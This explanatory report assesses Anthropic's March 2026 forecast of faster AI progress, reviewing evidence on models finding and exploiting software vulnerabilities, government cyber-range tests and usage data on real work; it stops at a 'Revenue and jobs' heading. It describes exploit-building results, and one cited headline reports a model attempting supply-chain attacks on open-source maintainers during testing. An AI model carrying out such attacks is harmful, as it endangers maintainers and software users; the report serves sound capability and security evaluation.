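# Anthropic's March 2026 prediction of far more dramatic AI progress within two years

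## What Anthropic claimed in March 2026

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use for programming, writing, research and office work. On 11 March 2026 the company announced a new research unit, the Anthropic Institute. Most of the announcement dealt with staff, hiring and policy work, but near the top Anthropic (2026) made a forecast about AI: "far more dramatic progress will follow in the next two years." The two years end in March 2028. Anthropic gave no number, probability or test for the forecast, but it did give a short argument, whose wording determines what would count as success or failure.

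The Institute studies how AI affects society and publishes what Anthropic learns from building it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it as Head of Public Benefit, a new title. The Institute combines three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of current models' abilities; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The founding hires were Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, the economist Anton Korinek, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Anthropic also mentioned new work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), a news report from the same day, covered the merger, the hires and the forecasting project but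 left out the two-year prediction. In May, Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda, which covers the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI-driven research and development.

### Models, training and agents

Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training the model rather than by hand. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next fragment, then shifts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After a vast number of these steps on books, web pages and code, developers train the model further on tasks, rewarding good results.

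The calculation all this takes is called compute, and companies buy it in the form of specialized chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains why compute matters so much to forecasters. He and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably at nearly every mental skill researchers can measure as developers add compute and training tasks. Without some regularity of that kind, a two-year forecast would be little more than a guess.

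Researchers measure improvement with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, so researchers can compare a model from 2026 with one from 2024 on the same test. Once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores can hardly rise any further, however much the models improve.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty program opens the files, edits the code, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the term has no settled definition. For that study, the company counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents.

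The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Anthropic points out that METR tests models in an idealized setting, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. Records of actual use show how much people let an agent do before they step in. A claim that models "can" do real work might rest on either kind of evidence, and the two can give very different figures.

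### The wording of the announcement

Anthropic began its argument with its own five-year history. The company took two years to release its first commercial model. Within another three, it wrote, it had models that can find severe security flaws in software, do "a wide range of real work", and "even begin to accelerate" the development of AI.

These three capability claims are in the present tense, so anyone could in principle have checked them in March 2026. They are also rather easy to satisfy, because Anthropic claimed that models can do certain things but did not say how often they succeed, how much human help they need or what the work costs. The wording on security would fit a model that found one severe flaw in a thousand attempts as well as one that found hundreds in a week. The claim about AI development is the most cautiously worded, since "even begin to" commits the company only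 to the start of an effect. Yet it matters most to the rest of the argument, because it is the only one of the three abilities that directly helps to make better models.

Anthropic then forecast "far more dramatic" progress without saying what it was comparing that progress to. The most obvious comparison is with the five years since the company's founding, which the preceding sentences describe, though the last three years would also fit. "Dramatic" also has no set measure. It could refer to what models can do or to how much they change the world, and a model may have an ability for years before most businesses use it. The first reading is more natural because the surrounding sentences are about abilities.

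Anthropic based its prediction on what it called one of its "core convictions": AI development is accelerating, in that "the improvements we make are compounding over time". A quantity can compound without its growth rate rising. If it starts at *C* and grows by a constant factor *g* each year, like savings earning a fixed rate of interest, it reaches *C* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. The yearly gain keeps getting larger while the growth rate stays the same. This is acceleration if the word refers to the yearly gain, but not if it means that *g* itself rises. Anthropic's sentence fits both readings, and the second is a much bolder claim.

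"Because of this", Anthropic wrote, extremely powerful AI of the kind its chief executive, Amodei, had described is coming "far sooner than many think". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses "powerful AI" for a system that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. Anthropic gave no date for the arrival of such a system. The two years apply to its prediction of "far more dramatic progress", whereas "far sooner than many think" depends on what many people think. For someone who expects such a system in 2060, even 2040 would be far sooner. The announcement would still be literally correct if powerful AI arrived in 2030.

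Anthropic wrote that "if this is right", society will shortly have to confront large problems, including changes to jobs, new threats and the values that AI systems express. It was therefore asking readers to plan around the forecast while allowing that it might be wrong. At the end of the list, the company asked who should know, and how anyone should govern the systems, if recursive self-improvement "does begin to occur". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own successors without human direction. Anthropic did not predict this. It claimed only that AI had begun to speed up AI development, which is compatible with people directing the work for a long time yet.

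### The documents behind the capability claims

The announcement linked to supporting documents. A PDF copy of the announcement on the Italian website Astrid preserves the link addresses in their original order, so readers can match the documents to the claims.

The three posts on software vulnerabilities all come from the Frontier Red Team's blog. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Growing Risk of LLM-Discovered 0-Days*, by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, is dated 5 February 2026. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, which the Anthropic blog lists under January 2026, concerns a project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center. The third is *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practice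 attacks.

For the "wide range of real work", Anthropic linked to the autonomy study of 18 February 2026 and to two pages from the Anthropic Economic Index, its project on AI and the labor market. One was the project's main page, and the other was the report *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 15 January. Anthropic (2025) started the project in February 2025 with an analysis of millions of anonymized conversations.

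The claim about speeding up AI development is based on a single document, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, in which Anthropic (2025) studied its own engineers and researchers.

Anthropic published all seven items, and they concern its own models, so none of them is an independent check. Much of the data was also several months old by March. The staff survey dates from August 2025. The laboratory project ran in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counted among its most advanced models when it wrote up the work. The January report on the Economic Index draws on conversations from November 2025. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and published on the day of its release. The age of the data matters little for a claim about what models can do, because a newer model can usually do at least as much, but it matters more for a claim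 about pace. A survey from one month, even one that asks people to recall the previous year, is weak evidence of a trend.

Anthropic appears to have cited no research to support the forecast or the sentence about compounding. It cited data on what its models could already do, but for its predictions it cited two essays by Amodei, its chief executive, *Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. These are the next links listed after the staff study.

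### Three forecasts that someone could test

The wording leaves room for at least three different forecasts, and evidence that settles one of them may say little about the others.

The most literal reading of Anthropic's prediction is that models will improve more between March 2026 and March 2028 than they did in the previous five years. To test this, a researcher needs scores on a single scale for the best models of early 2021, early 2026 and early 2028. Few benchmarks stay useful for seven years, so the researcher would probably have to combine several into one index.

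Whether the forecast comes true then depends largely on the choice of scale. A measure that doubles every year climbs from 1 to 32 in the five years before March 2026, a gain of 31, and from 32 to 128 in the two years after, a gain of 96. The second gain is about three times the first, so the forecast comes true even though the growth rate never changed. If progress is counted in doublings, the same history has five before March 2026 and two after, so the forecast fails. If a measure stands at *C* in March 2026 and grows by a factor *g* each year, the coming two years add *C*(*g*² − 1) and the past five added *C*(1 − *g*⁻⁵). The first amount is larger whenever *g*² + *g*⁻⁵ is greater than 2, so on this reading any steady growth rate above roughly 32% a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years, fulfils the forecast.

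A stricter version of the claim is that progress itself speeds up, so that each doubling takes less time after March 2026 than before. Testing this requires regular measurements on both sides of that date, enough to tell a lasting change from one unusually strong release. METR's time horizon is a natural candidate. In its January report, Anthropic called it a key indicator of AI progress.

Even a clear change in the pace of progress would not show what caused it. A company may progress faster simply because it spends far more on compute, without any help from its own models. Data from inside the companies is more direct evidence. Anthropic's later publication *When AI builds itself* reports the share of the company's code that Claude writes and the amount of code per engineer. However, these figures measure activity, and more code does not necessarily mean better models.

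In May 2026 Anthropic listed how to measure the overall speed of AI research among the open questions in the Institute's agenda, and wrote that it would be crucial to understand whether AI research "might start to see a compounding return". Two months earlier the company had called compounding a core conviction. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, since improvements might compound by some route other than AI doing the research. But the agenda suggests that Anthropic still had to establish what it had assumed in the announcement.

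**Powerful AI by March 2028.** This reading goes beyond what Anthropic wrote, but it is understandable. The announcement refers to Amodei's essay just after the two-year forecast. It also links to *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further off.

An average score could not settle this version, because a system must have every property in Amodei's definition. Experts would need to compare the model with the best people in many fields, including those where answers are harder to check than in mathematics and programming. Someone would have to give it assignments that last for weeks and let it work on its own. Engineers would have to work out how many copies the available chips can run, and at what speed. A model that outdid every living mathematician but could not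 direct a laboratory's experiments for two weeks would not qualify. Judges would also have to agree on which fields are relevant and how many of them make up "most", and Amodei accepted that people could disagree about the definition. Even the arrival of powerful AI would not prove that progress had sped up, since a steady trend might have reached the same point by the same date.

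## Finding severe software vulnerabilities

In March 2026, solid evidence supported Anthropic's claim that its models could find severe flaws in software, but there was far less evidence that models could turn a flaw into a working attack. On 6 March, five days before the announcement, the company's security researchers forecast that this would soon change. By December, Anthropic, several universities and a British government institute had published tests of that ability.

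### How a model looks for a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its authors did not intend. Many severe vulnerabilities involve memory. A program reserves a block of memory for data, and if it writes more than the block can hold, the surplus overwrites whatever is next to it. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who controls the surplus may be able to take over the program.

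Security teams have long searched for such mistakes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code, and it works well for mistakes that many inputs can trigger. It is much worse at finding mistakes that few inputs trigger. If a flaw appears only when four particular bytes of a file all have the right value, a random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion (256⁴) of triggering it. Modern fuzzers improve these odds by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the program and varying them. But some flaws depend on a particular sequence of events, and a fuzzer can run every line of the code without producing that sequence.

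A language model works as an agent on an isolated computer. It reads part of a program's code, looks for an assumption that might not always hold, and writes an input that should crash the program if the assumption is wrong. Then it runs the program with that input. If nothing goes wrong, the model reads more of the code and tries again. If the program crashes, separate software that monitors memory checks whether a real memory error occurred. People then assess how serious the error is.

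In the February study behind Anthropic's claim, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in CGIF, a small library for GIF images. The library's developers had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. This is almost always true, but Claude understood the compression method well enough to see when it fails, and produced a file that proved it. In the document program GhostScript, Claude found a flaw only after fuzzing and a first analysis of the code had both failed to find one.

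### The evidence in March 2026

For that study, the researchers put Claude Opus 4.6 on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They gave it ordinary programming tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them and no special software to guide the search. Although some of the projects had been running fuzzers for years, Claude found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, some of them unnoticed for decades.

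The researchers concentrated on memory errors because these are relatively easy to verify. Claude removed duplicates from the confirmed crashes and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's security staff then checked each of the early findings and wrote the fixes by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help. This checking made false alarms unlikely, but the count is a poor guide to how well the model finds other kinds of flaw, such as a program that runs normally but lets in someone without a password.

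Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since the study coincided with the model's release. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) covered the news the same day as an exclusive. A reader commenting under Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) objected that Anthropic had described only three of the hundreds of flaws it reported finding, and doubted that an attacker could use one of the three. In lebovic's *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, another commenter agreed that the study read like marketing but called the model a real advance, saying it had just found them a vulnerability after more than a hundred uninterrupted steps.

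Two weeks after publication, a contributor to Openwall's security mailing list (2026) traced the three flaws to changes in the projects' public code, which is independent evidence that the maintainers had taken them seriously. The flaws still lacked CVE numbers, which the industry uses to track known vulnerabilities, and the GhostScript fix was not yet in a released version. The public had only Anthropic's word for the number and severity of the several hundred other flaws.

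Anthropic also cited a critical-infrastructure project in which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), working with Anthropic, used Claude to reconstruct known attacks so that defenders could test whether their protections would stop them. Rebuilding a complex attack from a written description can take programmers weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). ALOHA, an agent the laboratory built on Claude, took three hours to reconstruct an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant. The comparison with weeks is the laboratory's own estimate. When a tool failed during one run, Claude switched to another known method on its own, but it was not looking for unknown flaws. The project is therefore better evidence that AI speeds up security work than that it finds severe vulnerabilities.

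The Firefox study is stronger evidence, because the people who develop the browser judged the findings. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find previously reported flaws in old versions of Firefox. It found many of them, but it might have read about them in training. They then asked it to search the current version, where any new flaw had to be the model's own discovery. It reported the first one after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

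Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. These yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high-severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as developers fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. There was only about one vulnerability for every five reports, although Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that every report described a real bug. Someone has to sort the dangerous bugs from the harmless ones. Mozilla had invited Anthropic to send everything in bulk and had researchers to sort it, but many open-source projects depend on small teams or volunteers with no security staff.

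### From finding flaws to exploiting them

An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws and asked it to build exploits for them. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target computer, which no web page should be able to do. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits were crude. An ordinary copy of Firefox would have stopped them, but the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, above all the sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do.

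The researchers estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, which favored defenders for the moment. But they wrote that, given the rate of progress, the gap was "unlikely" to last very long. They did not say when it would close or what would count as closing it.

The gap shrank drastically at Anthropic within a month. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was better than its predecessors at most things and especially strong in security. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with it and counted 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview gained partial control in another 29 cases. These figures count successful attempts, so they may include many exploits of the same flaw.

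A second test used about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets. In other work, Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that also escaped the browser's sandbox, the protection that would have stopped the two crude exploits in March. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

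The researchers had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do any of this. They attribute the ability to general gains in programming, reasoning and autonomy. This is probably the most important detail for the two-year prediction, because it means a broad improvement in models can take an ability from nearly absent to reliable in a single release.

The March forecast may not have required much extrapolation, however. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues published what they had found over the previous month, so Anthropic was testing the new model at about the time of the forecast. Its researchers may already have seen early results.

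Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for every flaw it found, including one in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart. The lowest cost figures also need care. One run costing less than $50 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but it was one of a thousand runs that cost almost $20,000 altogether, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. The full search also produced several dozen other findings.

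### Counting and repairing the flaws

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public. It wanted them to repair important software before others had a similar model. By the April announcement, the company had counted thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities beyond the few it described.

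Claude assigned most of those severity ratings itself. To check them, Anthropic paid security contractors to review 198 reports. The contractors gave the same rating as Claude in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The agreement was good, but the sample was small and probably not typical, because Anthropic sent the highest-severity findings to human reviewers first. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain of the ratings for the rest.

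Outsiders could not check much either, because maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the others would have helped attackers. For some of those, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document and changes if anyone alters it. Once the flaw is repaired and the document is public, readers can recalculate the code to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. They cannot use the hash to check how severe a flaw is or whether the total is right.

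By May there were public tests with a fixed set of flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two of them. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the V8 program, on 21 of them, and no other model in the standard test reached it on any. ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, has 898 repaired flaws in widely used software. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks (about 17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15 (about 2%).

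Anthropic ran the Claude models in both tests, but on ExploitBench, software scored the attempts and the benchmark's creators verified the results. The main ExploitGym figures come from tests with some protections turned off. Both benchmarks gave the model a known flaw to work on, so neither tested whether it could find and exploit one entirely on its own. The lead did not last long. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

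Cheng and colleagues also measured how much simulated money Anthropic's models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital currency. The total doubled about every 1.1 months among models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months from Opus 4.5 onward. This is one of the few results that show the growth rate increasing, which the stricter reading of Anthropic's prediction requires. But the updated test has only twelve contracts, and success on one valuable contract can change the total a lot.

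Finding more flaws makes people safer only once someone repairs them, and publishing a repair creates its own risk. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed, and attack computers that have not yet installed the update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how quickly models can do this. Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox repairs in about 12 hours. The typical repair in that set was public for 19 days before it reached users in a new version. The model also built 8 full exploits from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

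These experiments cover only one stage of an attack. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The results do suggest that some human ratings need revising. Microsoft had judged that attackers were unlikely, or less likely, to exploit 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and gained full control with one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

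Maintainers have since fixed many more flaws. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than before. The figures do not include the number of flaws still unfixed or the number of users who have installed the updates.

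### Attacks on simulated networks

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models from several companies, is a more independent source. Completing one of its cyber ranges involves planning, exploring and recovering from mistakes as well as exploiting flaws.

In April, AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to get through. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

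The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and AISI had deliberately left a route through it. AISI acknowledged that its ranges also lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm. So it spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

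The institute expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

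The test conditions made the task easier in several ways. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) notes that the models ran without the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, almost as if an attacker had already got a foothold. The network had automatic security controls but nobody watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, which meant fewer ways in but less to search.

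A security team might well have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of activity, so the result is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded company undetected. It is much stronger evidence about the gap that Anthropic's researchers described in March, because no one had planted a flaw or told the models where to look. They had to find the weaknesses and exploit them in the same run. AISI also regards the result as "a floor" for what the models can do.

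The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to place both models in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical". Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

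Results on real products are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports results on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. The gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them has therefore narrowed greatly since March, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

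Criminals do not seem to need the strongest models. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency linked the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

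## Doing a wide range of real work

Anthropic's claim that its models could "take on a wide range of real work" is hard to test because it could mean several things. It could mean that people give Claude many kinds of task, that Claude finishes them without supervision, that it does them well enough that nobody has to redo them, or that companies produce more or employ fewer people as a result. The documents that Anthropic linked to in March contain good data on the variety of tasks and on supervision. Their evidence on quality comes mainly from Claude's own judgment, and their figures on output and jobs are estimates rather than measurements.

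### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is based on records of what people ask Claude to do. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025.

To protect privacy, Claude rather than a person reads the anonymized transcripts and answers set questions about each. It matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks, and classifies its purpose as work, coursework or personal. It also labels the conversation "automation" if the user hands over the task, such as translating a paragraph, or "augmentation" if the user works with Claude or learns from it, such as by developing an essay together over many messages.

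The January report added "economic primitives", simple measures of a task's complexity, the skills involved, its purpose, how much Claude decides for itself, and whether it succeeds. One measure of complexity is Claude's estimate of how long a person would need without AI. Anthropic compared some of Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had shared as feedback. It kept the questions for which Claude's answers were usually right in direction, even when the exact values were off. Comparisons between types of task are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

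### What people ask Claude to do

Claude identified more than 3,000 different work tasks in the Claude.ai sample, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and correcting software errors alone accounted for 6%. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API exchanges. Only 46% of Claude.ai use was for work.

People were already using Claude in more varied ways by the March announcement. Anthropic published the next edition of the Index on 24 March, using February data, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. NeuronFeed reports that the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% of Claude.ai use. But some of the new variety came from personal questions about sports, shopping and home maintenance, so it is weaker evidence of a wider range of work.

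The January report also estimates how much of each job Claude could do. In 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had appeared in Claude conversations, up from 36% in earlier work. A task's appearance only means that someone had tried it, so Anthropic calculated "effective AI coverage". This measure multiplies the share of working time each task takes by Claude's success rate on it, then adds up the results for the whole job. If a task takes 60% of the week and Claude succeeds at it 70% of the time, it adds 42 percentage points.

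Data entry workers score high on this measure, even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two takes up most of their day. Microbiologists score lower than the number of covered tasks would suggest because Claude cannot do their laboratory work. Even this better measure does not show that Claude has replaced any labor. Anthropic points out that a conversation about a lecture may not shorten the time a teacher spends giving it.

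### How much Claude does alone

For its February 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic examined Claude Code, its programming agent, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its API. The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months, but the longest runs had grown much longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

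This growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that its models could work more independently than people let them. But the length of a run is a rough measure of independence, since a faster model may finish the same work sooner.

Beginners let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

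Nearly half of the actions on the API were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent. This probably overstates programming's share of the jobs people give to agents, because a programming job with hundreds of file edits counts hundreds of times. Claude classified 73% of the actions as having some human involvement. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes mistakenly reported human involvement, so the true figure is probably lower. The researchers also could not always tell real work from tests, so an agent that appeared to trade cryptocurrency might not have been using real money.

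### How good the work is

In the January report, Claude rated its own work successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API exchanges. The API figure may be lower because the researchers could see only one request and one answer at a time, whereas Claude.ai users can correct mistakes as they go. Longer tasks failed more often. On the API, the success rate was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour, 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours, and about 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

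That figure resembles METR's time horizon, but METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose what to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate will overstate the model's ability. If they bring harder tasks to each new model, the rate may stay flat even as the models improve greatly. Usage data can therefore support Anthropic's claim about what its models could do in March, but is a poor test of the prediction that followed.

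Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over the next decade. Allowing for tasks that AI fails to complete cut that estimate to about 1.0 points.

Independent tests on other professions already existed when Anthropic made its claim. In September 2025 its competitor OpenAI published GDPval, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole freelance projects such as animations and architectural designs. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Both results are too old to describe the models of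 late 2026, but they show how much a model's success depends on whether it gets a well-defined task or an entire project.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

FrontierCode is a newer and stricter test of programming from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It measures whether the maintainers of an open-source project would merge a model's change, meaning add it to the official version. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argued that models could already write correct code and that researchers should ask whether it was good code.

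The model works alone on a real problem from a real project. *FrontierCode 1.1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the grading. Hidden tests check the code, and criteria written by maintainers cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions. A change can pass every test and still lose points if other programmers would find it hard to maintain.

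In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison.

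The 49.1% is an average score, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would accept exactly 49.1% of the model's changes. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise earns points for each criterion it meets, up to 100%. If every task counts equally, at least 49.1% of the attempts must therefore have met all the essential requirements. The share is higher if some of those attempts lost points on other criteria.

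Cognition writes that people still have to step in because models have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated limits and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people see the problem, but its benchmark results support the point. Even in programming, where models are strongest, the best ones still fall well short of a perfect score on large changes.

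### How people used Claude later in 2026

The newest Index, from June, covers agents better than the January report did. Anthropic (2026) found that 93% of chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work, produced something identifiable, such as an explanation, a document or code. Documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations, at 20%.

How much people delegated depended heavily on the product they used. In the typical chat or Cowork session that produced a blog post or article, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times. In the typical Claude Code session for the same kind of writing, the user gave one instruction. Claude Code users more often choose Anthropic's strongest models, but a smaller gap remained when both groups used the same model. Software design and user habits therefore affect how much work people hand over, as does the model's ability.

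Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 86% said it had made them faster. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgment and knowledge of the situation.

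Scientists' use of Claude is also uneven. In a study of 207,049 sessions, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions. However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that generating ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

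### Revenue and jobs

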